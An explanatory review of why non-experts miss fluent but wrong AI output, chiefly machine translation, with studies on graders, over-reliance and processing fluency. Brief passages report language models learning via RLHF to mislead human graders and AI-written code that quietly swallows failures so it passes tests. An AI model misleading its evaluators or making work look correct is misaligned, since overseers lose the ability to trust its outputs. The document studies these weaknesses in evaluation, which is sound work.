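# Why non-experts miss fluent errors in specialist AI output, and what this does to evaluation

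## What a fluent error is, and who can see it

A fluent error is a mistake in an output that reads as well as a correct one would. Fluent errors matter most when people ask an AI system for work they cannot do themselves, such as a translation from a language they never learned, an answer about a drug or a contract, a program, or a statistical analysis. A non-expert is a person who lacks the skill a particular task requires, and who can often judge the output by little except how it reads. Research on machine translation provides much of the vocabulary for this problem and some of its clearest examples.

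Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, gave visitors to a language museum in Washington a puzzle. A fictional Spanish speaker had lost something in the building, and visitors had to retrace her steps from her messages, which came with English translations. One message, "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas", means "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages", but the translation given was "Write letters and signs of many languages". Visitors then chose between a photograph of a floor near an elevator, with characters from many languages spread across it, and one of a wall of green sticky notes about favourite foreign words. The speaker had been at the elevator, but anyone who relies on the English will choose the sticky notes.

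The English is a little abrupt for a message about where someone has been, but it is grammatical, it makes sense, and most of it is right. Only the verb is badly wrong, and a reader has to know that "pisé" comes from "pisar", to step on, to see that. Xiao and colleagues made their examples deliberately, sampling translations from language models and altering the Spanish until errors appeared, because naturally occurring errors would not fit the museum task. The error in another of their sentences is even harder to notice. "Vi una historia cobrar vida", which means "I saw a story come to life", became "I saw history come to life", which few English readers would question.

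### Fluency and adequacy

Fluency is how well formed and natural an output reads, whether or not it is right. Adequacy is how much of the source's meaning a translation preserves. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, point out that the two need different evidence, since fluency depends largely on the translation alone, while adequacy depends on both the source and the translation. A museum visitor who doesn't know Spanish can see both sentences but can read only the translation, apart from perhaps a word like "letras" in the source, which is enough to judge fluency but far from enough to judge adequacy.

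A fluent translation can drop content, reverse a relation, change a name or add a claim. It can also settle something the source left open. Gain and colleagues give the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which doesn't make clear whose proposal it was. A translation that makes it Mohan's without support from the context has added a fact. It may well read more clearly than a faithful version because the ambiguity is gone.

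In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) called fluent but inadequate translations "misleading" and counted 434 of them, just under 1%, among 43,911 segments that systems had produced for a 2016 translation competition. The figure describes systems from a decade ago and does not carry over to current ones. The worry behind it still applies, which was that the neural systems then coming into use were more fluent than their predecessors and sometimes produced fluent text unrelated to the input.

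A translation can also be less fluent than another but about as adequate. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), professional translators scored hospital discharge sheets on a five-point scale without knowing whether a machine or a person had translated them. The machine's Spanish translations scored clearly lower than the professionals' for fluency (3.82 against 4.20) but about the same for adequacy (4.61 against 4.70). A parent who judged those sheets by how they read would have marked down a translation that was mostly right.

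Text outside translation can also be fluent but wrong, although "adequacy" does not apply because there is no source sentence to preserve. A legal argument has to fit the law in force and an analysis has to fit the data, and a reader cannot check either from the text alone.

### Non-expert at what?

Whether someone is a non-expert depends on the task. A physicist is a non-expert in contract law, and a doctor is usually a non-expert in Mandarin.

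The knowledge needed to catch an error can be split between two people, such as a doctor and a patient who don't share a language. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, took passages of doctors' speech from recordings of real clinic visits, read them aloud into the app for translation into six languages, and had professionals translate the results back into English. The instruction "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning". The doctor can't catch this error because they don't understand the translation, and the patient can't because the sentence sounds reasonable and they don't know what the doctor said.

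A clinician judged a third of the app's 84 translations clinically wrong, compared with about 5% of the interpreters'. The sample was small, with the same 14 passages of speech used for all six languages, and results vary considerably by tool and language. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found no potentially harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations of four written instruction sheets into three languages, and five in the translations by Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate.

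In law, a non-expert can understand the language of a judgment and still miss its errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes models attempting the entry exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Their judgments cited statutes that do not exist and applied real provisions where they were irrelevant, yet GPT-4.1's prose was nearly indistinguishable from a professional's. The paper warns that this can give non-experts a "false sense of legal correctness." A physicist would see competent legal writing in such a judgment, while a lawyer could at least look up the statute.

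People sometimes miss errors they are able to find because they don't check. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the lawyers who filed a court brief with six invented case citations. They had the skill to find the errors but did not use it. A warning or a deadline extension might have helped them, but it would do little for a museum visitor who doesn't know Spanish.

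### Measuring what a grader misses

A grader is a person or model that judges outputs, for a benchmark or for training. To measure how often graders are wrong, researchers need reference labels, which are the verdicts they treat as correct. These usually come from experts or from a test. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds. For questions about long passages, the labels came from three to five readers with no time limit, while the graders had three minutes. For programming problems, a program counted as correct if it passed every test in a set, which averaged 34 tests per problem.

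The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that a grader accepts as right. Wen and colleagues call it the human false positive rate. As a formula:

false approval rate = wrong outputs approved ÷ all wrong outputs

A grader's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for their false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs they approve. Suppose 90 of 100 translations are right, and a grader who knows no Spanish approves all 100. The grader agrees with the reference labels 90% of the time but has a false approval rate of 100%. If the same grader approves all 100 translations from a better system that gets 99 right, agreement rises to 99%, although the grader still misses every error.

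Reference labels can be wrong, because even experts miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in the system's ratings, and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct outputs. They caught 29% of planted ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Teaching quality is more subjective than the meaning of a Spanish verb, so these rates are weak evidence about translators. But when the experts who label a study's outputs miss an error, they mark a wrong output as correct, and a grader who approves it is scored as right.

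### The user, the benchmark grader and the annotator

The same fluent error does different damage depending on who meets it. Take "Write letters and signs of many languages" once more.

- A user acts on the sentence and goes to the wrong place.
- A benchmark grader marks the sentence as a good translation, and the system's published score overstates its skill.
- An annotator, meaning a grader whose ratings feed into training, rates the sentence highly, and training pushes the next model towards text that sounds right.

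A user who acts on an output that is wrong is over-relying on the system. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice, and distinguish both from trust. Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is what a person does in a particular case. People can rely on a system they distrust if they have no alternative, which is roughly what Xiao and colleagues found among visitors who spoke no Spanish. Some researchers use "over-reliance" more broadly. Ibrahim and colleagues also include giving a task to a system that should not have it, even before any particular output is wrong.

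The harm an error causes depends on the decision based on it. In another version of the museum puzzle, the alternative to the elevator floor was a photograph of a girl looking at a newspaper on a screen. The mistranslation was the same, but "letters and signs of many languages" still pointed to the right picture. At the other extreme, Martindale and Carpuat mention a Palestinian man whom Israeli police mistakenly arrested in 2017 because of an inaccurate Facebook translation.

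Martindale and Carpuat expected adequacy to affect a reader's trust only if the reader later learns that the translation was wrong. Users sometimes do learn this, but a grader or an annotator usually moves on to the next item. Graders' and annotators' errors also have wider effects than a single user's, because they affect rankings that other people consult or, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly), the behaviour of a later model.

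One person can do all three jobs at once. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type in their own questions, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Their votes help to rank models, and Wen and colleagues used the same kind of votes to train a model.

### Errors that show and errors that stay hidden

Users notice some errors without any special skill, as when a program crashes. Others stay hidden, such as a mistranslated dosage in a well-formed sentence.

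The discharge sheets that Martos and colleagues studied, some translated by machine and some by people, contain some errors that readers can notice and some that they can't. One sheet listed "changes in poetry" as something to expect after surgery, where the English had "changes in sensation". Nobody will take that literally, though a reader may not be able to work out the intended word. In another, the nasogastric tube, whose position families had to check before each feeding, became a "test tube". A parent who has been shown the tube might guess the meaning. A third sheet, with instructions for days when a child feels unwell, left out the line about taking rescue medication. Nothing on the page looks odd after such an omission, which the translators put in the most harmful category.

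Ordinary use filters out visible errors. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) compared programmers' conversations with AI systems and the AI-generated code that programmers saved in their projects. Errors in the basic algorithm appeared 54 times in the conversations and 7 times in the saved code, probably because programmers rarely keep code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. The two counts come from different collections, so the ratio is rough.

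Such filtering raises the share of hidden errors among those that remain. For illustration, suppose a system makes 50 self-revealing errors and 50 hidden ones, and its users catch 90% of the self-revealing errors and 10% of the hidden ones. Fifty errors survive, and 45 of them are hidden. Users of the finished product will notice few mistakes and may conclude that the system makes few.

Faulty code can also run without crashing. *AIRA* (2026) describes AI-written programs that compile, pass their tests and then fail quietly. A failed step normally raises an exception, a signal that stops the program unless other code deals with the problem. These programs catch the exception, do nothing about it and return a value that looks normal. Whether such an error is hidden depends partly on who is looking. A programmer can find it by reading the code, but someone who builds software only by describing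 it to an AI system is much less likely to notice it. Such users work from what they see on the screen while the system works on the code, according to DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026).

### What a check costs

A non-expert could in principle check anything by learning the skill or paying someone who has it. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much time and money checking takes compared with producing the output.

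In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write. Someone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it takes years.

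A single output can be easy to check in one respect and very hard to check in another. Wei's examples of things that are easy to check include a large website, since any layperson can see whether it works. But a layperson can't see whether the site stores passwords safely. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) uses security as its example of work that is harder to check than to produce, because the code may be fairly easy to write, while confirming that it has no vulnerabilities can take a full audit.

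For a non-expert, the knowledge a check requires matters more than the time it takes. Someone who has never played sudoku can learn the rules in a minute and then check a solution. A bilingual reader can compare two short sentences in Spanish and English in a few seconds, but a person who knows no Spanish would need months of study first. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) makes a similar point about statistics, observing that verifying whether an analysis suits the data requires the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. People who hand over the task because they lack that knowledge are therefore unable to check the result.

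Experts can sometimes do the difficult part of checking in advance. As Wei notes, an answer key makes any proposed answer to a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does much the same for a program. In a benchmark, experts write the reference labels once, and those labels can then be used to grade many systems. This doesn't help a patient with a new discharge sheet, who has no key to compare it with.

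## How people judge text they cannot check

Readers who can't check whether a text is correct still have to decide what to do with it. Most rely on features that are easier to judge, treating fluency, detail, references and a confident tone as signs that the text is correct.

Judging a text by how well it is written is often sensible when the author is human. Someone who can write three orderly pages on drug interactions, with the right terms in the right places, has usually studied pharmacology, and the writing of someone who hasn't tends to show it. Pantazi et al. argue more generally that accepting what one hears is efficient as long as most of it is accurate. They add that people tend to believe information even when warned that it is inaccurate. Language models weaken the connection between writing well and being right, because they write well about almost anything, including subjects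 on which they make mistakes.

### Why fluency becomes less useful as systems improve

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an old translation system gets 80% of its outputs right. Of the right outputs 90% are fluent, but of the wrong ones only 20% are, because the system tends to mangle the grammar when it loses the meaning. A new system gets 95% right, and nearly everything it produces is fluent, including 99% of the right outputs and 97% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 outputs from each system:

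| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Right and fluent | 7,200 | 9,405 |
| Right but awkward | 800 | 95 |
| Wrong and fluent | 400 | 485 |
| Wrong and awkward | 1,600 | 15 |

Errors fall from 2,000 to 500 (20% of outputs to 5%), but fluent errors rise from 400 to 485 (4% to 4.85%).

The likelihood ratio measures how much a reader can learn from fluency. It is the share of right outputs that are fluent divided by the share of wrong outputs that are fluent. For the old system it is 90 ÷ 20, or 4.5, and for the new one 99 ÷ 97, or about 1.02. Multiplying the odds that an output is right by this ratio gives the odds after the reader has noticed that the output is fluent. The odds rise from 4:1 to 18:1 with the old system, but only from 19:1 to about 19.4:1 with the new one.

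A reader who discarded every awkward translation from the old system would cut the error rate from 20% to 5.3%, but would lose 800 good translations. Doing the same with the new system would cut the error rate only from 5% to 4.9%. The reader is better off overall because far more of the translations are right, but their own judgement now adds almost nothing, since they accept 97% of the wrong translations, up from 20%.

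A benchmark grader who approves whatever is fluent would also overestimate how much the system had improved. The grader would score the old system at 76% and the new one at 98.9%, when the true figures are 80% and 95%.

The rise in fluent errors depends on the accuracy assumed for the new system. If 98% of its outputs were right and the other rates stayed the same, fluent errors would fall to 1.94% of outputs. The likelihood ratio would still be 1.02, because it depends only on how often right and wrong outputs are fluent. A system can therefore become much safer to use while its remaining errors become harder for a non-expert to spot.

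### Ease of reading and judged truth

Psychologists use "processing fluency" to mean how easy a person finds it to take in a piece of information. It differs from the fluency of a translation, which is a property of the text, although well-formed text is usually easier to take in.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied how easy statements were to read while keeping the wording the same. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", and asked whether each was true. Some appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often. Because the colour of a statement has no bearing on its truth, Reber and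 Schwarz concluded that ease of processing itself affects judgements of truth.

The usual explanation is that people notice how easy a statement was to take in, but not why. Ease often goes with truth. A claim that is coherent, fits what a person already knows or is widely accepted will usually be easier to process. People go wrong when the ease comes from something else, such as the colour of the print.

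The effect of colour was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. A pooled analysis of 70 studies found that repeating a statement makes it seem truer by about 0.49 standard deviations. Neither figure measures how much weight people give to good prose in a long chatbot answer. Martindale and Carpuat's work on translation comes closer to measuring this, since their readers reacted more strongly to awkward sentences than to misleading ones.

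People can learn to treat fluency as a sign that a statement is false. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) trained participants to do this, and found the usual link between fluency and truth harder to reverse when the training used repetition than when it used colour contrast. But such training depends on someone telling the learner which statements were false. People who read machine translations from a language they don't know seldom get that feedback, so they have little chance to learn that fluency is no longer a good sign of accuracy.

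### Whether judging a task takes the skill to do it

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that people often need the same skill to do a task well as to recognise whether they or anyone else has done it well. They tested Cornell University students on humour, grammar and logic, and asked them to estimate how they ranked against others. Students in the bottom quarter ranked on average at the 12th percentile but estimated that they were at the 62nd.

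Two further results are more directly relevant to AI output. Some weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning asked the best and worst scorers to grade other students' answers. The worst scorers graded less accurately, and they did not lower their opinion of their own work after seeing better answers. In the logic study, brief training made weak students better at recognising which of their own answers were wrong.

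Critics have raised serious statistical objections to the gap between the 12th and 62nd percentiles. If everyone guessed that they were at the 62nd percentile, the bottom quarter, whose average position is between the 12th and 13th percentiles, would overrate themselves by about 50 points, and the top quarter would underrate themselves by about 25. The graph would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though skilled people would have no more insight into their own ability than unskilled people.

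Luck widens the gap, because some people land in the bottom quarter after a bad day and their estimates look inflated even if they know their usual ability well. Krueger and Mueller (2002) attributed the pattern largely to this regression effect and people's general tendency to think themselves above average. Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) found that on hard tasks the best performers could misjudge their rank as badly as the worst. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) compared 929 people's estimates of their intelligence with their test scores, using methods less open to these artefacts, and found little sign of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

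Some evidence supports the other side of the dispute. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) ran large replications with grammar and logic questions and concluded that low performers really are somewhat worse at telling whether their answers are right.

These objections mostly concern how people rank themselves, but the user of an AI translation is judging somebody else's work. Kruger and Dunning's grading result is the relevant one, and regression to the mean does not easily explain it. If luck had put some able students among the worst scorers, that should have made the two groups of graders look more alike. However, the result comes from a small number of students grading one kind of test, and the principle behind it has exceptions. For example, most people can check a finished sudoku they could not have solved.

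Non-experts sometimes know their limits. A museum visitor who speaks no Spanish is aware of it, but still cannot tell that "write" in the English translation should have been "stepped on". Kruger and Dunning's worry that people don't recognize their own incompetence applies better to those with partial knowledge, such as a reader who follows every sentence of a legal judgment and therefore believes they can assess it.

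### What readers learn from a model's explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. The 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice items from academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, or trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o, all old models by current standards.

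Steyvers and colleagues also extracted the models' own confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, which users don't see in the text. This let them compare readers with models on the same task. Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

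| | Readers' AUC | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.59 | 0.78 |

Readers did only a little better than guessing. Those who rated their knowledge of a subject above 50% were not reliably better than the rest (0.60 against 0.58 for GPT-3.5).

The models' probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better than the readers did, so they contained some useful information about reliability that the explanations failed to convey. This complicates a popular account of the problem. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi uses the word "epistemia" for the mistake of treating linguistic plausibility as a substitute for truth, which is a fair description of the readers' error. He also argues that a model can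 separate reliable claims from unreliable ones only by analogy with patterns in language. The probabilities were informative whether or not he is right about the mechanism.

Readers were also too confident. For GPT-3.5, the average gap between readers' confidence and the answers' actual accuracy was 26 percentage points, compared with 10 for the model's own confidence. Part of this is due to the choice of questions, which deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. As a result, GPT-4o was right on 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment but on 85% of the larger set they came from, so a reader who knew roughly how accurate the model usually was would have looked overconfident. The AUC figures avoid this problem because they depend on how a reader ranks the answers, not on the reader's overall confidence.

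A second experiment varied the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Across all three models, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which measures how well people told them apart, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the third version, but the difference was not reliable.

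Confident wording also raised people's confidence, which could be useful when the wording matched the model's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues selected the ratings where it did, so that "I am not sure" went with answers the model was unsure of. Among those ratings, the AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, and these did not improve. A reader who learned that an answer was doubtful still didn't know which answer was right. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

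Evidence from outside the model can create the same false assurance. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judging factual claims without help had little confidence in their verdicts. With retrieved passages or a model's explanations, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their verdicts were wrong. It was higher with retrieved passages than with explanations alone.

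### Arguments for wrong answers

An explanation can change people's minds even on subjects they understand. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from two tests of everyday common sense, each with the right answer and a wrong one. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is a bedroom. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. Its argument against the bedroom was that people in many households share one.

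Participants then read the argument for each answer, the argument against it or both, and rated how plausible the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Palta and colleagues collected 3,000 of these ratings and compared them with ratings from an earlier study, in which people had judged the same answers without seeing any arguments.

Supporting arguments raised the scores of wrong answers by 0.47 points on one test and 0.45 on the other. Surprisingly, they lowered the scores of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious. Without arguments, right answers scored 1.76 points above wrong ones on the first test and 1.94 on the second. With a supporting argument beside each answer, the gap shrank to 1.03 and 1.05 points, a reduction of more than 40% on both tests.

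Opposing arguments had a larger effect on right answers, which fell by 1.39 and 1.08 points. When people read both sides, right answers still fell by about 0.7 points, while wrong ones hardly changed.

Different people gave the ratings with and without arguments, so the study can't show whether any individual changed their mind. On the first test, ratings of right and wrong answers moved in opposite directions when people saw supporting arguments, and the overall shift fell just short of statistical significance when Palta and colleagues pooled them. Everyone has some experience of bedrooms and radios, but Palta and colleagues think the risk might be greater in technical fields, where readers have less knowledge of their own to check an argument against. They didn't test this.

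Argument length made almost no difference in Palta and colleagues' study, which seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' result. But the two studies varied length very differently. Steyvers and colleagues compared statements of about nine words with long explanations, which had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Palta and colleagues looked at natural variation among arguments written to the same instructions. Palta and colleagues' participants could also judge the content for themselves, so they needed length less as a clue.

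### Density and references

Readers with research training use surface cues too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators assessed chatbots' answers to 23 prompts over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. Two analysts assessed the same answers and then studied the evaluators' scores and comments. All five were researchers in communication technologies and sciences.

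The evaluators tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were good. One of them marked down a clear and complete answer for being "too brief". On a question about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, wrote 386. The analysts found that the quality of the information in Gemini's answer did not match the answer's length, and the evaluators did not always object.

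The detailed scoring forms didn't prevent this. Evaluators had separate criteria for correctness, depth, relevance, consistency and more, but they often confused the criteria and scored their general impression. They also disagreed widely. Three evaluators rated the relevance of one answer about a train journey. One gave it the lowest possible score because it contained no timetable, another gave it a middling score for much the same reason, and the third gave it the highest score without comment.

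In the last round, the prompts were about things that do not exist. One was about changes in a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education". Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes drawn from other UNESCO documents. None of the evaluators reported the contradiction, although they could have found it without knowing anything about UNESCO by checking whether the two halves of the answer were consistent.

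This is suggestive evidence from a very small study. The evaluators came from one institution and complained of an overwhelming workload, which probably made them rely more on appearances. Oliveira and colleagues did not test the same answer with and without references, so they cannot say how much difference the references alone made. Their paper also lists different chatbots in its text and its overview table, which makes the comparisons between systems hard to use.

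### Invented terms that look real

Technical vocabulary is another sign of expertise that a model can produce without any knowledge behind it. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests whether language models admit to not knowing a term, using more than 60,000 names and terms for things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen made the terms by recombining parts of real ones. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then substituted it for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". They kept only combinations that never appeared in a collection of about 3.4 billion documents, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "pericline circuit".

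Jung and Gonen checked that their invented terms looked realistic by asking two fluent English speakers to rate the plausibility of 50 of them alongside 10 rare but real terms. The invented terms scored higher, averaging 3.89 on a five-point scale against 3.50 for the real ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The two raters hardly agreed about which terms were plausible. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.06. Jung and Gonen take this to mean that whether a technical term looks well formed is highly subjective for people outside the field. The raters agreed more about names of events, conferences and creative works, with a kappa of 0.32, and the real names scored somewhat higher, at 4.29 against 3.71.

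The instructions limit what these ratings can show. Jung and Gonen told the raters that some items might be imaginary, and that an imaginary term could still earn a high score if it sounded like a complete, intended idea. The raters were therefore judging form, and were not asked whether "levamisole dermatitis" was a real disease. With two raters and ten real terms, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. Still, it suggests that the look of a term would do little to help a non-expert decide whether it is real.

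Models often explain invented terms as if they were real. Gemini 3.6 Flash made this mistake in about 42% of cases when asked what an invented term meant, but wrongly said the term was real in only about 6% when asked directly whether it existed. A user who meets an unfamiliar term is more likely to ask what it means, since they have no reason to doubt that it exists. According to Jung and Gonen, web search often helps models recognise invented terms, but they expect it to help less with rare terms and in languages other than English. Across seven of the models they tested, invented terms that more closely resembled real ones were somewhat more likely to get a made-up answer, with a correlation of about 0.2.

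## Experiments with readers who do not know the language

Translation is the best setting for testing how non-experts handle fluent errors, because a careful, well-educated person may know no Spanish at all. Researchers can therefore give the same sentences to people who differ mainly in whether they know the language. In law or medicine, specialist knowledge is hard to separate from education and general reasoning ability. Researchers can also hide the source text from people who do know the language, so that they keep their skill but can't check the translation against the original.

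### An early experiment on trust

In their 2018 pilot, Martindale and Carpuat asked how much less people trust a system after it produces a misleading translation, a rare type of error they had counted in the 2016 competition data. They expected misleading translations to reduce trust more than awkward ones. In an earlier face-recognition experiment, people had lost more trust after accepting a wrong suggestion than after rejecting one.

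In one experiment, 89 participants, all in the United States, read five machine translations of news passages. Everyone saw the same good translations of the first, second, third and fifth passages. For the fourth, 29 people saw a good translation, 32 an awkward one and 28 a misleading one, each from a different system. Participants rated their trust in each translation and in the system, then saw a human translation and could revise their ratings.

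The awkward translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, although trust recovered after the next good translation. The misleading one cut it by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the control group. Readers' average trust in the misleading translation itself did not fall after they saw the human version. It was 3.00 before and 3.11 after, a difference that chance could easily explain.

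That is odd, because the human translation contradicted what they had just read. Some readers may not have noticed. Martindale and Carpuat tested whether participants understood the machine translation, but not the human one. They also used only one example of each kind of error, and the awkward passage was so garbled that half of the participants who got every other comprehension question right got the question about it wrong. The groups also differed from the start, with 57% of the misleading group having a positive opinion of machine translation, against 31% of the awkward group. The pilot is decent evidence that garbled text puts readers off, but weak evidence that they forgive errors of meaning they have understood.

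### The museum study

Seven years later, Xiao and colleagues, who included Martindale and Carpuat, had readers act on the translations. They analysed the responses of 452 visitors who tried the lost-item puzzle at the language museum. Of these visitors, 63 said they knew no Spanish, 353 said they knew some and 36 said they knew it well.

Each visitor received four messages. The first and last had correct translations, and the second and third contained errors. Xiao and colleagues assigned each visitor at random to one of three kinds of error:

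- a fluency error that left the right picture identifiable, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" for a message about a stringed instrument in a display case;
- an adequacy error that did not affect the choice of picture;
- an adequacy error that pointed to the wrong picture.

As with the message about the elevator floor, the same mistranslation could be harmless or harmful depending on the pictures.

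Visitors saw the Spanish and the English together. They rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose a picture and rated their confidence in the choice. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

| Knowledge of Spanish | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed adequacy errors | Chose worse when the translation pointed to the wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (63 people) | No | No | Yes |
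| Some (353) | Yes | No | Yes |
| High (36) | Yes | Yes | No |

"Noticed" here means that a group rated the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones. Visitors recognised bad English but missed changes of meaning, the errors that mattered most, even though most of them knew some Spanish.

The result for visitors who knew no Spanish is harder to explain, because the fluency errors were visible in the English. One translation contained "the children's bros" where the Spanish had children's books. Native English speakers had detected these errors when Xiao and colleagues tested the sentences beforehand. The small size of the group may be part of the reason. If random assignment divided the 63 people evenly, only about 21 of them saw fluency errors, and each saw two, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate ability to notice them.

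### Relying on a translation without believing it

Xiao and colleagues concluded that visitors who didn't speak Spanish used the translations because they had no way to assess them and didn't know what else to do. This differs from the obvious explanation for over-reliance, that people believe whatever reads well. Visitors who knew less Spanish were less confident in their choices. Confidence did not vary reliably with the type of error, so people were about as sure of themselves with a misleading translation as with a correct one. Visitors who lost points to misleading translations were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but this did not help those who knew too little Spanish to compare them.

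The puzzle's design limits how far this conclusion generalizes. Visitors had to pick one of two pictures and could not decline or ask for help. Even those who strongly doubted the English had nothing better to go on, so it was reasonable to choose the picture it described. The study shows that doubt does little to help a reader who has to act anyway, but it doesn't measure how many doubtful readers would look for a translator if they could.

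Some clinicians have as little choice about relying on machine translation as the museum visitors did. In *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 clinicians in the United States about patients with whom they shared no language. One family doctor said they used Google Translate out of "sheer desperation" on early-morning rounds, after waiting 15 minutes for an interpreter. A surgeon used it only for Spanish, which they knew well enough to check the result. That rule is sensible, but the museum visitors who knew some Spanish show how easily people can overestimate what they can check.

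Finding out about an error made visitors slightly less willing to use the translator again. They rated their willingness on a five-point scale at the end of the puzzle. The average was 3.00 among those who had seen harmless adequacy errors, 2.90 among those who had seen adequacy errors that pointed to the wrong picture, and 2.81 among those who had seen fluency errors. The first group was significantly more willing than the other two, although the differences were tiny. This fits Martindale and Carpuat's expectation that errors of meaning affect trust only when readers learn of them, since a visitor who chose the right picture despite a mistranslation had no reason to suspect one.

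### How many errors of meaning stay hidden

Popović (2020), in *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output*, estimated what share of a system's errors readers would miss, which the museum study does not show. The material was almost 20,000 words of film and product reviews that three online systems had translated from English into Croatian and Serbian. Native speakers of the target language first read only the translation and marked whatever they could not understand. About two weeks later, they compared it with the English and marked changes of meaning.

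The readers marked 1,963 words, about one in ten, as serious errors of meaning. On the first reading, they had found 45% of those words incomprehensible, so a reader would at least have known something was wrong. They had marked another 25% as slightly odd and had not objected to the remaining 30%. In one review, a mummy's ghost became a mother's ghost, and in another, "extremely uncomfortable" became "extremely awkward".

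Omissions were even harder to notice. On first reading, the annotators had sensed a gap in only about one in nine of the places where content was missing. They also suspected omissions where nothing was missing, usually near other errors. They could not make sense of 660 words that were accurate, often because of mistakes nearby.

Popović looked for types of error that readers could learn to watch for, with little success. Ambiguous words accounted for 24% of the fully hidden errors and 27% of the errors that made no sense. A reader who knew that a system often got ambiguous words wrong would still not know which sentences to doubt.

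Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021), in *Machine Translation Believability*, took a more direct approach and asked readers to rate believability, defined as how likely a translation seems to match its source when the reader cannot see the source. Sixty-three salaried translators rated English machine translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. They rated fluency and believability from the English alone, then adequacy with the source in front of them.

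Believability correlated with fluency at 0.94 and with adequacy at 0.73. It was therefore a much better guide to adequacy than guessing, partly because these systems often lost the meaning and the grammar together. Raters also used their sense of what people are likely to say. They found "we need a human body. we should eat it" fluent but not believable.

About 22% of the inadequate translations were still believable. In one talk, a film-maker whose negatives had burned explained that the negative of a film called "Sputnik" was elsewhere and had survived. One system translated this as a statement that "putnik" was an interactive film, which is wrong but gives a reader little reason to doubt it.

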